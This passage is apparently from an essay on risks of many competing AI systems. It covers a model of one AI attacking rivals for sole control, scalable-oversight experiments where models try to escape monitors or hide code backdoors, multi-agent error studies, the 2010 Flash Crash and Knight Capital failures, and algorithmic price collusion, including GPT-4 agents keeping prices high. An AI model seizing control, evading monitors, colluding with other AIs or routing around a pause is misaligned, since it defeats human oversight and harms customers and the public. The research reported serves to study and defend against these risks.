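In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, attack time averages 30, lag time 15 and defence time 3. If these are days, the second AI will on average have its defence ready on day 18, twelve days before the attack. But nobody would know such numbers exactly, so the example treats each time as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 for attack and lag time and 1 for defence time.

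The first AI prevails if lag time plus defence time minus attack time is greater than zero. This quantity averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12. If the three times vary independently, its standard deviation is the square root of 3² + 1² + 3², or about 4.36. Zero is then about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, so in this example the first AI prevails only about three times in a thousand.

The result is very sensitive to the averages. If the attack took 15 days instead of 30 and nothing else changed, the first AI's chance of winning would rise from 0.3% to about 75%. In another of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the average lag is 60, the average attack time is 6 and the average defence time is 3, so the first AI is practically certain to win.

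People who cannot put numbers on these times may still have views about which are longer. The first AI always wins if defence takes longer than attack, or if the lag is longer than the attack time. Someone who expects the lag to be months, and attack and defence to take days, might give those cases a combined probability of 92%. The chance of a unipolar outcome would then be at least 92%, because the first AI could also win in some of the remaining cases.

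Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that both conditions are fairly likely. Cyberattacks may be easier than defence, and AI progress may come in unpredictable jumps that leave long gaps between one project and the next. More projects would tend to shorten the gaps. So the outcome they consider safer may also be less likely, unless people act to change the odds.

The first AI might also choose not to attack. In a more detailed version of the model, the AI weights the value of attacking by its estimated chance of winning, then compares the result with the value of leaving its rival alone. It will attack on any chance of success if it would lose nothing by failing, but it needs to be more confident if failure would bring retaliation or end profitable trade. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has further reason to defend itself, because a rival may already be preparing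 an attack.

Adding more rivals also favours defence, because an AI that wants sole control has to defeat every one of them. This protection would be weaker if the rivals shared a model or security software, since one method of attack might then work against all of them and make many rivals no harder to defeat than one.

The model assumes that the AIs do not bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein defend this assumption by arguing that the leader could accept concessions and then attack anyway, so the other AI would have no reason to make them. In 2008, Yudkowsky suggested that AIs might make binding agreements by examining one another's source code. If that worked, rivals might survive even when a successful attack was possible, but their agreement would not have to protect humans.

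A low probability of one AI winning means that many AIs will probably remain, but people might still be unable to see what those AIs are doing, judge it, correct it or stop it. The model leaves out human efforts to detect and disable dangerous AIs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein regard it as an open question whether such efforts could work, and they point out that having more AI projects would make detection harder.

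### Overseeing a stronger system

Scalable oversight is one proposal for overseeing very capable AIs, in which weaker systems that people trust supervise stronger ones that they don't. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how the success of this oversight changes as the capability gap between the two grows.

The researchers had language models play games in which one side, the "Guard", tried to keep control and the other, the "Houdini", tried to escape it. From the results, they gave each model an Elo rating, the kind used in chess, for each role. They compared these with a general rating based on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent should win about 9% of the time. A model's skill at a particular game may rise faster or slower than its general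 rating, so the same gap in general ratings can favour different sides in different games.

There were four games, and the last column gives the Guard's estimated chance of success when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find and vote out a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two opposed debaters is right | 51.7% |
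| Backdoor Code | Notice a harmful behaviour hidden in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The Debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. None of the four figures is very reassuring. Engels and colleagues also estimated them from curves fitted to their results, and did not observe Guards winning at these rates against opponents 400 points stronger.

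The games differed in which side gained more from greater intelligence. In Debate, judges improved with general ability while debaters stayed about the same. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than defenders. To succeed, an attacker had to write code that passed its original tests, gave a wrong result on an input the attacker chose, and escaped the Guard's notice. Stronger models did better mostly because more of their backdoors worked. They were no more likely to hide a working backdoor from the Guard.

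In Wargames, an escaping AI and its monitor each submitted five actions a month for five simulated months, and a third model decided what happened. Stronger monitors did better, but stronger escaping AIs did not, perhaps because models of all strengths used similar strategies. A model might also perform quite differently in a real escape attempt than it does when describing one.

The estimates already assume the best arrangement of intermediate steps. People could use a weak Guard to oversee a slightly stronger AI, then trust that AI to oversee the next, instead of having the Guard oversee a very strong AI directly. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but a single failure ruins the whole chain, as in a group where any bad agent is fatal. Two steps with a 70% chance of success each would both succeed only 49% of the time if they were independent.

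The same arithmetic applies over time. Engels and colleagues imagine that people repeat such a process at regular intervals, and that any failure means permanent loss of control. If each round had a 1% chance of failure, the chance of still being in control would fall to half after about 69 rounds.

The experiment has limits. The researchers told the models to behave deceptively, and the players included GPT-4o and other models that are now old. In Debate, they assumed the two debaters would really oppose each other, but more advanced systems might work together to fool the judge. The method is also largely untried outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

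Still, the results point to one possible advantage of having many AIs. If several are at about the same level, people might use one to watch another, whereas a single AI far ahead of the rest could be watched only by much weaker Guards. By the Elo formula, a Guard 100 points behind in the skills the game requires would win about 36% of the time, four times as often as one 400 points behind. But the stronger Guard would be useful only if people could trust it, and at a 10% rate of alignment most candidates would be untrustworthy. A Guard based on the same model as the AI it watched might also miss faults they shared.

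### Errors in teams of agents

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in which several agents shared a task. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and type of task. The tasks included searching the web, analysing companies' finances, planning in Minecraft, doing office work, repairing software and operating a computer by typed commands. Single agents and teams had the same total computing budget.

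In an "independent" team, the agents worked separately, and the system joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In a "centralised" team, one agent, the orchestrator, gave the others their tasks and checked their work. The remaining teams either let agents debate as equals or combined an orchestrator with some direct communication between agents.

Averaged over the six sets of tasks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, centralised teams 46.3% and independent teams 37.0%. Central checking roughly made up for the harm of splitting the work, but on average it did no better than a single agent.

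Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4. These figures estimate, from records of the agents' work, how much extra computation coordination problems caused. They are not failure rates, and the two kinds of team differed far less in how many tasks they failed. In a statistical analysis that controlled for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect of its own on success.

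The kinds of mistake differed more clearly. Agents in independent teams left out necessary information in 24.1% of cases, compared with 8.3% in centralised teams. They contradicted themselves in 16.8%, compared with 9.1%. But the orchestrator introduced a new type of error. Agents in centralised teams misunderstood messages or got in one another's way in 1.8% of cases, and this rose to 12.4% in teams with both an orchestrator and direct communication between agents.

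The results behind these averages varied widely between tasks. In financial analysis, one agent could study a company's official filings while others looked at news and operations, and centralised teams did 80.8% better than single agents. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before, and centralised teams did 50.3% worse than single agents, while independent teams did 70% worse. In one case, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three turns, while a centralised team assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the materials. On the command-line tasks, independent teams did slightly better than single agents, and centralised teams did 19.2% worse.

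Kim and colleagues say the independent teams did poorly on average because their agents had no way to correct one another. The fixed budget may also have contributed, because each agent in a team had less computation than an agent working alone. Even when one agent in a team finds a good answer, that is enough only if somebody can recognise it. The independent teams never voted, so the experiment doesn't show what a majority decision would have achieved.

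Central checking also took more turns. A centralised team averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 11.4 for an independent team and 7.2 for a single agent. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents, and the largest teams tested had only nine agents. In a small trial on the web-searching tasks, centralised teams of mixed models did 12.6 percentage points worse than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. An overseer who mixed models to avoid shared errors might therefore have to accept weaker performance.

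All the agents in these teams worked for the same user on the same task, so the experiment is closer to one firm managing its own agents than to a market. An orchestrator could tell the others what to do, and none of them had a competitor's reason to hide its mistakes or refuse a correction.

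## The Flash Crash of 2010 and the Knight Capital failure of 2012

Unlike the agents in Kim and colleagues' teams, the trading programs on financial markets belong to many competing firms, and people have long experience overseeing them. Two failures in the United States allow a comparison between a market of many programs and a single program. On 6 May 2010, in the "Flash Crash", prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour while many firms' programs traded with one another. On 1 August 2012, a single faulty program at the broker Knight Capital lost the firm more than $460 million.

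### What happened on 6 May 2010

The crash began in the market for E-minis, which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices. Investors trade them to bet on the stock market as a whole or to protect themselves against a fall. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, investigated the crash together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their account at length.

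At 2:32 p.m. New York time, when prices were already unusually volatile and buyers were becoming scarce, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* identifies the company as Waddell & Reed and notes that it had made similar trades for decades. The company used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

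Under that rule, the program's own sales could lead it to sell faster. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, so the program tries to sell about 900 in the next. If the buyers quickly resell to one another and volume doubles, the program will then try to sell about 1,800, even though nobody new wants to own the contracts.

High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought many of the E-minis at first but soon began to resell them, often to one another. Arbitrageurs bought E-minis while selling shares or funds that followed the same index, which spread the fall from futures to the stock market. By 2:45 the mutual fund company's program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders came to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

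At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), the only place where E-minis trade, automatically paused trading for five seconds. The pause was designed to interrupt chains of "stop orders", which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger the next. If a chain was about to move the price of an E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent at the time, the exchange's computers stopped matching buyers with sellers. Traders could still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. The exchange then held an auction to find a new starting price, as it did at the beginning of each trading day.

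When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. By 3:08 it was almost back to its level before the fall. The pause gave buyers a chance to place orders before anyone could sell again, although we can't tell from a single episode what would have happened without it.

Many individual shares kept falling after E-minis had begun to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble and Accenture, among others, under its own rule for shares whose prices moved too sharply. But shares, unlike E-minis, trade in many places. According to CME Group, orders went to other venues that may have had fewer buyers and may not have coordinated with the New York exchange. Accenture, which had traded at about $40 a few minutes earlier, sold for one cent at 2:47:54. Apple shares briefly traded at almost $100,000.

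### Undoing the trades

Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at least 60% away from 2:40 prices. Many came from ordinary investors whose stop orders had turned into sales at whatever price was available. As the markets closed, stock exchange officials agreed to cancel trades that were at least 60% off, the SEC later reported. They eventually voided 20,761 trades in 326 securities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments*.

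The cut-off was fairly arbitrary. If a share had stood at $40, the exchanges could reverse a sale at $15 but not one at $17. Their guideline for events involving five or more securities was only 10%, though they could choose a higher figure. The Federal Register (2010) records that traders found the process unclear and that it added to the confusion that day. Investors who had sold during the fall could not know what they still owned until the officials had decided which sales to reverse.

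### Five months to an official explanation

The episode lasted 36 minutes, from the start of the large sale to the recovery of E-minis, but the official explanation took almost five months. Twelve days after the crash, staff of the CFTC and SEC published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) and warned that trading data were slow to analyse because they were neither standardised nor fully automated. The SEC (2010) announced the final report on 1 October.

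The argument continued after that report, which relied partly on an early version of a study by Kirilenko and colleagues. They had records of every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before, including the accounts on both sides. They picked out accounts that bought and sold throughout the day without building up large holdings, and called the most active of these High Frequency Traders. In the published version, they found that the High Frequency Traders kept the same pattern of buying and selling when prices fell, while the less active accounts in this group changed theirs.

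Kirilenko and colleagues also found that both groups together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000. They could pass contracts along quickly, but they could not hold that many until long-term buyers arrived. So the market could crash without any of the high-frequency programs malfunctioning. An overseer who inspected one of them that afternoon might have found it trading as it had all week.

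In April 2015 the US government gave a further explanation when it charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader based in London, with "spoofing", or placing orders that he intended to cancel. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) quotes the CFTC's head of enforcement as saying that Sarao was at least significantly responsible for an order imbalance that was one of the conditions behind the crash. The following January, Eric Aldrich, Gregory Laughlin and Joseph Grundfest, a former SEC commissioner, responded that their study of trading at the scale of milliseconds made it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash (Fortune, 2016).

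In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. They present evidence that arbitrage between markets broke down, so the seller had to rely on the buyers in a single venue. How the program sold is also in dispute. The data company Nanex argued that it never placed orders that would trade immediately, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were of that kind.

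Some of these explanations could be true together, since a large sale does more damage when buyers are scarce and the links between markets are failing. But they suggest different remedies. In *The Telltale Trade*, Daly attributed the crash to one badly timed trade rather than a fault in the system, which would mean that sellers should use better programs. Nautilus describes modern markets as "interactively complex" and "tightly coupled", meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee and trouble spreads before anyone can step in. On that view, banning one kind of trade would leave many other ways for a crash to start. Almost six years after the crash, WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) reported that nobody knew exactly what had happened.

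### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The cause of Knight Capital's failure is much clearer than that of the Flash Crash. Knight was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to SMARS, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

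The fault had built up over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of SMARS called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers. The code included a counter that told the program to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme for retail investors at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, and Knight intended to delete the old code.
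4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last. Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check, and nobody did.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter. If a customer wanted 1,000 shares, for example, the server would keep sending orders long after it had bought them. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to SMARS.

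While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's faulty code traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes, or almost 1.9 million per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others by mistake. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made up more than half of all trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

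### Why Knight's staff did not stop it sooner

From about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's systems sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them. Nobody acted on them before trading began or used them to find the fault afterwards.

Senior staff noticed when the market opened that a large position was building up in one of Knight's internal accounts. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones were coming from. The monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy. It also did not display the account's limit or send an alert when Knight exceeded it, so someone watching the screen had to remember the limit and notice the breach.

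The account had a limit of $2 million. If Knight's unwanted positions had grown steadily to their final total of $6.65 billion, they would have passed that limit in less than a second. An automatic rule could have halted the orders almost at once. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group, but SMARS had nothing like them.

Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to diagnose the problem while the program continued to trade. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they too began to send unwanted orders.

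This mistake bears on the idea that one owner is better placed to correct many copies of a system. Knight could change all its servers without asking anyone's permission, but its staff misunderstood which copy was faulty and spread the fault from one copy to all eight.

### Comparing the two failures

Knight was in a better position to see what was going wrong because it owned the program, the warning messages and the account records, and needed nothing from outside the firm. During the Flash Crash, traders could see E-mini prices and the nearest orders, but not who had placed them. Investigators could get that information only afterwards. But Knight's staff ignored the most useful messages and had a poor tool for watching the rest, so their access helped little.

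The Flash Crash might have been predictable. INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* compares early signs of a crash to the weak first waves of an earthquake, and recommends closer attention to arbitrage between markets. But researchers who look for warning signs already know when the crash happened, and a sign that preceded one crash might also appear on many days without one.

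The causes of Knight's failure were also easier to judge. The SEC could identify the server, the missing code and the untested change from 2005, whereas researchers still disagreed about the Flash Crash years later. But a firm with a $2 million limit should not be acquiring billions of dollars of shares, and that was clear without knowing about the eighth server. Knight's staff looked for the cause before stopping the program, and the search took most of the time that mattered. The Chicago exchange's computers checked only whether the price was about to move too far, so the pause could work before anyone knew why the price was falling.

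Neither failure was fully corrected. After the Flash Crash, the stock exchanges could cancel trades because they had records of them and authority over both sides, but people who had traded at prices 59% off got nothing back. Knight made its failure worse when it tried to repair its program, and it had to take a loss of over $460 million on the shares.

The two events differed most in how they were stopped. An automatic five-second pause halted E-mini trading in 2010, whereas Knight's program sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes in 2012. The pause worked because every E-mini order passed through one exchange with one rule. Shares traded in many venues, and when one exchange slowed trading, orders moved elsewhere. The E-mini market had many independent traders, but it was more centralised than the share market, so its successful pause doesn't show that markets are easier to stop than single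 programs.

Spreading trading among many firms did help in 2012. Knight's SMARS system normally handled only about 1% of trading in American shares, and Knight's competitors kept operating during the failure. If a single firm had handled all trading, the same error could have left investors with nobody else to trade with.

### The rules that followed

After the Flash Crash, regulators tried to give the stock market something closer to the shared pause that had existed for E-minis. In 2010, the SEC and the major exchanges began a trial of circuit breakers, which halted trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, as PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* (2010) describes. When all exchanges halt trading in a share together, orders can't move from a paused exchange to one that is still open.

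A system called "limit up-limit down" later replaced the trial. It prevents trades outside a band around a share's recent average price, and pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band. The SEC made it permanent in 2019. The band improves on a halt alone because it blocks extreme trades, which leaves fewer for officials to cancel.

The exchanges also adopted clearer rules for cancelling trades, and in November 2010 the SEC approved a ban on "stub quotes". These were placeholder offers to buy or sell at absurd prices, such as one cent, that traders never expected anyone to accept.

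The slow investigation strengthened the case for a consolidated audit trail, a single database that follows orders and trades across venues. The SEC ordered the exchanges to create one in 2012, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. The database should make it much easier to work out who traded with whom, but it cannot by itself halt a crash. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would not contain the E-mini trades that the Flash Crash began with. The two agencies' joint advisory committee, which made recommendations after the crash, has been inactive since 2014, according to the CFTC.

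A third reform, the market-access rule the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach the market. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset financial limits, that appear to be duplicates, or that have unreasonable prices or sizes. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

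The market-access rule already applied to Knight in August 2012. Its compliance department had concluded that the firm complied, after listing the existing controls and confirming that they worked as intended. The department did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to make real offers. It fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

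In its first case under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what the failure had already cost the firm. Knight had a strong financial reason to prevent such an accident, full authority over its program and a legal duty to check its orders, but it still lacked a control that would have shut the program off.

### How far this applies to AI agents

The trading programs in 2010 and 2012 were narrow. The mutual fund company's program followed a formula for selling, and SMARS repeated an instruction. Neither could make a new plan when interrupted, and SMARS did nothing to prevent Knight's staff from disconnecting it. A capable AI agent that was paused in one place might look for another way to finish its task, much as orders for shares moved to other venues in 2010, but it could choose from a far wider range of actions.

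Financial markets also have prices, which make simple rules possible. An exchange can define a price move of 10% in five minutes as dangerous without understanding why anyone is trading. It would be much harder to set such a threshold for agents that write software, negotiate contracts or answer letters, because a sudden rise in activity could mean either that something had gone wrong or that the agents were doing useful work.

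Trades are also unusually easy to cancel, because the exchange has a record of them and can return the money and shares to their previous owners. If an agent publishes a private document, nobody can undo the publication in the same way.

The largest difference is that no single exchange handles everything AI agents do. They may act through websites, e-mail, payment services and other companies' software, each with its own operator. Anyone who wants to give agent markets circuit breakers and audit trails therefore has to create checkpoints that agents cannot avoid and persuade the operators to enforce the same rules.

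## Pricing algorithms and economies that stop serving people

The trading failures of 2010 and 2012 were sudden, and people noticed them quickly. A market can also harm people slowly, even while every program in it does what its owner wants. Economists have measured a mild form of this in pricing, where software designed to maximize each seller's profit can raise prices above what customers would pay under normal competition.

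Some writers on AI fear a much worse outcome, in which automated companies trade mainly with one another and people can no longer afford what they need. Nobody has observed this, but people have starved in the past while markets kept operating.

### How pricing programs learn to charge more

Sellers can collude without making an agreement. Each may keep its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts its price. Economists call this tacit collusion. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs could arrive at it on their own.

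The simulated market had two firms, each with a production cost of 1 per unit. In each period, the firms set their prices at the same time, each choosing from 15 options. If each firm had chosen its best price for that period alone, both would have charged about 1.47. A monopolist owning both firms would have charged about 1.92.

A type of program known as a Q-learning algorithm set each firm's price. It kept a table that estimated how much profit each price would bring in the long run, given what both firms had charged in the previous period. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 prices to choose from, the table had 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated one of them:

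new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate for the next period)

Here α is the weight the program gives to new experience, and δ is how much it values a profit one period later compared with the same profit now. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. If the old estimate was 5.80, the program has just earned 0.30, and its best estimate for the next period is 6.00, the entry rises to 5.83. The programs chose prices at random at first, then relied more and more on their tables.

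The programs could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% the profit under monopoly. The programs reached between 70% and 90% over a wide range of settings. In the version the researchers studied most closely, the figure was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

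High prices can last because a firm may lose more than it gains by cutting its price. In this market, each firm earns about 0.338 per period if both charge the monopoly price. A firm that undercuts the other can earn about 0.412 for one period. If the other firm then charges the competitive price forever, both will earn 0.223 per period. So the firm that undercut gains 0.074 once and loses 0.115 in every later period. It does better to keep its price high if it values profit in the next period at more than about 40% of the same profit today.

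The programs' behaviour partly fitted this reasoning. When Calvano and colleagues reduced δ to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%. They also forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program then cut its price to about 1.54, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The undercutting program lost money overall in more than 95% of cases. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

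### Whether the programs really punish one another

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same simulated market, and prices again settled, on average, about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. As before, when one program was forced to cut its price, its rival usually cut its own price too, and then both prices recovered.

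But in 960 of the pairs, the rival also cut its price when the researchers forced the other program to *raise* its price, which makes little sense as a way to discourage undercutting. In about nine out of ten pairs, prices eventually returned to the same place from every possible starting combination, so they would have recovered after any disturbance.

A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs. But when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated the best possible response to each rival's fixed strategy, they found that a program could have raised its profits by 17.5% on average. The high prices survived because the programs had never tried that response. Calvano and colleagues had found much smaller missed gains, and most of the programs in the replication trained under somewhat different rules, so the size of the gain may depend on the set-up.

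*Learning to Charge More* (2025) also describes how prices can stay high without pricing programs punishing each other for price cuts. In its theory, programs that stop experimenting stay at whatever prices they have reached, even if those are far above the competitive level.

Customers pay the same whichever explanation is right, but the explanations suggest different remedies. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained with different partners, and stopped them from learning further, the price increase shrank by 80%. A regulator might be able to lower prices, then, by making one seller replace its program. The effect might not last, because Calvano and colleagues found that newly paired programs partly restored the high prices when they kept learning.

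Another objection is that the programs learn too slowly to matter. At typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices changed once an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) addresses this problem with a newer kind of learning algorithm. Firms could also train programs in a simulation first, but each program would then have to compete against a rival it had not trained with.

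### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies German petrol stations, many of which seem to have adopted AI pricing software around 2017. German stations must report every price change to a public authority, so the researchers had detailed price records, but they did not know which stations used the software.

They inferred this from sudden changes in stations' behavior, such as changing prices more often or responding to rivals more quickly. A station counted as an adopter if it showed at least two of four such changes within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the middle of 2017.

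Stations that adopted the software might also have had better managers or busier locations. To account for this, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign that head office was encouraging adoption. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarise the results in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised margins, the difference between the retail and wholesale price, by about 15%. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose almost 40% if all of them adopted, compared with areas where none did.

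Two findings suggest that the software weakened competition and didn't just predict demand well. Margins did not rise at stations without local competitors, though those stations could have used better predictions just as easily. In areas with two or three stations, Assad and colleagues found no increase unless every station adopted the software.

In an earlier draft of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) reported that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in an area had adopted the software, which would make sense if the programs were learning. The increase in that draft was 3.2 cents per litre, or about €1.60 for a 50-litre tank. Stations with the software also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately. The software may have helped some drivers, since the highest prices fell at stations with no competitors.

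This evidence is indirect. The researchers had no proof that any company had broken the law, and they could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software. If the stations did, the software company might have coordinated prices by combining its customers' data, without the programs having to learn collusion from one another.

Germany required petrol stations to publish their prices, partly to strengthen competition. Drivers can use the data to find cheap petrol, but Clark and Ershov point out that pricing programs can use it to track every rival's prices. A measure that helps overseers and customers see the market may also make tacit collusion easier.

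A more recent German rule seems to have had the opposite of its intended effect. Since 1 April 2026, fuel stations may raise prices only once a day, at noon, but can lower them at any time. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the government wanted to limit the effect of the oil shortage caused by the war in the Middle East. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026), an early evaluation, found that the rule increased petrol margins by 5 to 6 cents per litre and had no significant effect on diesel margins. A station that can raise its price only once a day may set it higher to be safe. The government could see every price and change the rules, but it misjudged how sellers would respond.

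### Language models as price-setters

Language models may need no training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 set prices in almost the same simulated market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each of two firms had its own agent, which saw the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits. In each period the agent chose a price and wrote down its plans, which it received again in the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

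The researchers ran the market 42 times for 300 periods, using two versions of the instructions. In the first, they repeated that the agent should not do anything that reduced profit. In the second, they reminded it that undercutting its competitor usually leads to more sales. Both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged about 1.69 with the second version and were considerably higher with the first, sometimes exceeding even the monopoly price.

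The agents' plans suggest why. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To check whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the simulation and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 5% of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by a similar amount.

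In February 2026 they repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first version of the instructions. Prices averaged 1.79, and the firms earned about 43% of the extra profit a monopoly would have earned. After two years of improvements, the models therefore still tended to set prices above the competitive level.

Both firms in these tests used the same model, but real competitors may not. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several kinds of difference between competitors, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They instructed "patient" agents to maximise profit over a long period.

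| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more data on its rival's prices than the other | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one using a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion was weaker when the models differed in patience or information, but differences in model size had almost no effect on it. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one to follow. When Keppo and colleagues paired a language model with a Q-learning program, prices stayed within 8% of the competitive level.

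A market of different AI systems may therefore be less likely to collude than a market of copies, though this depends on how the systems differ. Adding sellers beyond three also reduced collusion. But these were markets for one simple product, and five sellers that failed to collude over 1,000 periods might do so given longer.

### What the law can reach

Competition law in most countries forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices, but it generally allows a firm to charge a high price because it expects its rivals to do the same. Clark and Ershov conclude that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most places, even if the result for customers is the same as under a cartel.

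Recent legal action has mostly concerned software that several competitors share. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. A settlement that the two sides proposed in November 2025 would stop the software from using competitors' current private data to set rents, and would let RealPage train its models only on private data at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues' results somewhat support this approach, since collusion weakened when one agent had less information about the other. In 2025 New York banned software that collects information from several landlords and recommends rents, and California made it illegal to pressure a business into accepting a shared algorithm's recommended price.

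Courts have not treated shared pricing software as illegal in itself. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately bought the same software, because the purchases alone did not restrain competition.

None of these measures would do much about independent programs that learn to keep prices high. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could test programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag any that respond to price cuts in ways that keep prices high. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's work suggests that such a test could mislead, since a program may appear to punish price cuts when it would respond the same way to anything. Language models are even harder to test. ChatGPT said it would not lead a seller to collude when Fish and colleagues asked it, and a small change in a model's instructions can change the prices it sets.

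Regulators may respond by holding firms responsible for the results. Fish and colleagues quote a Justice Department official, Daniel Glad, who said in 2026, "'The model did it' is not compliance." But costs and demand also affect prices, so a firm could still reasonably ask how high a price has to be before it counts as evidence of collusion.

### Famine under a market and under central command

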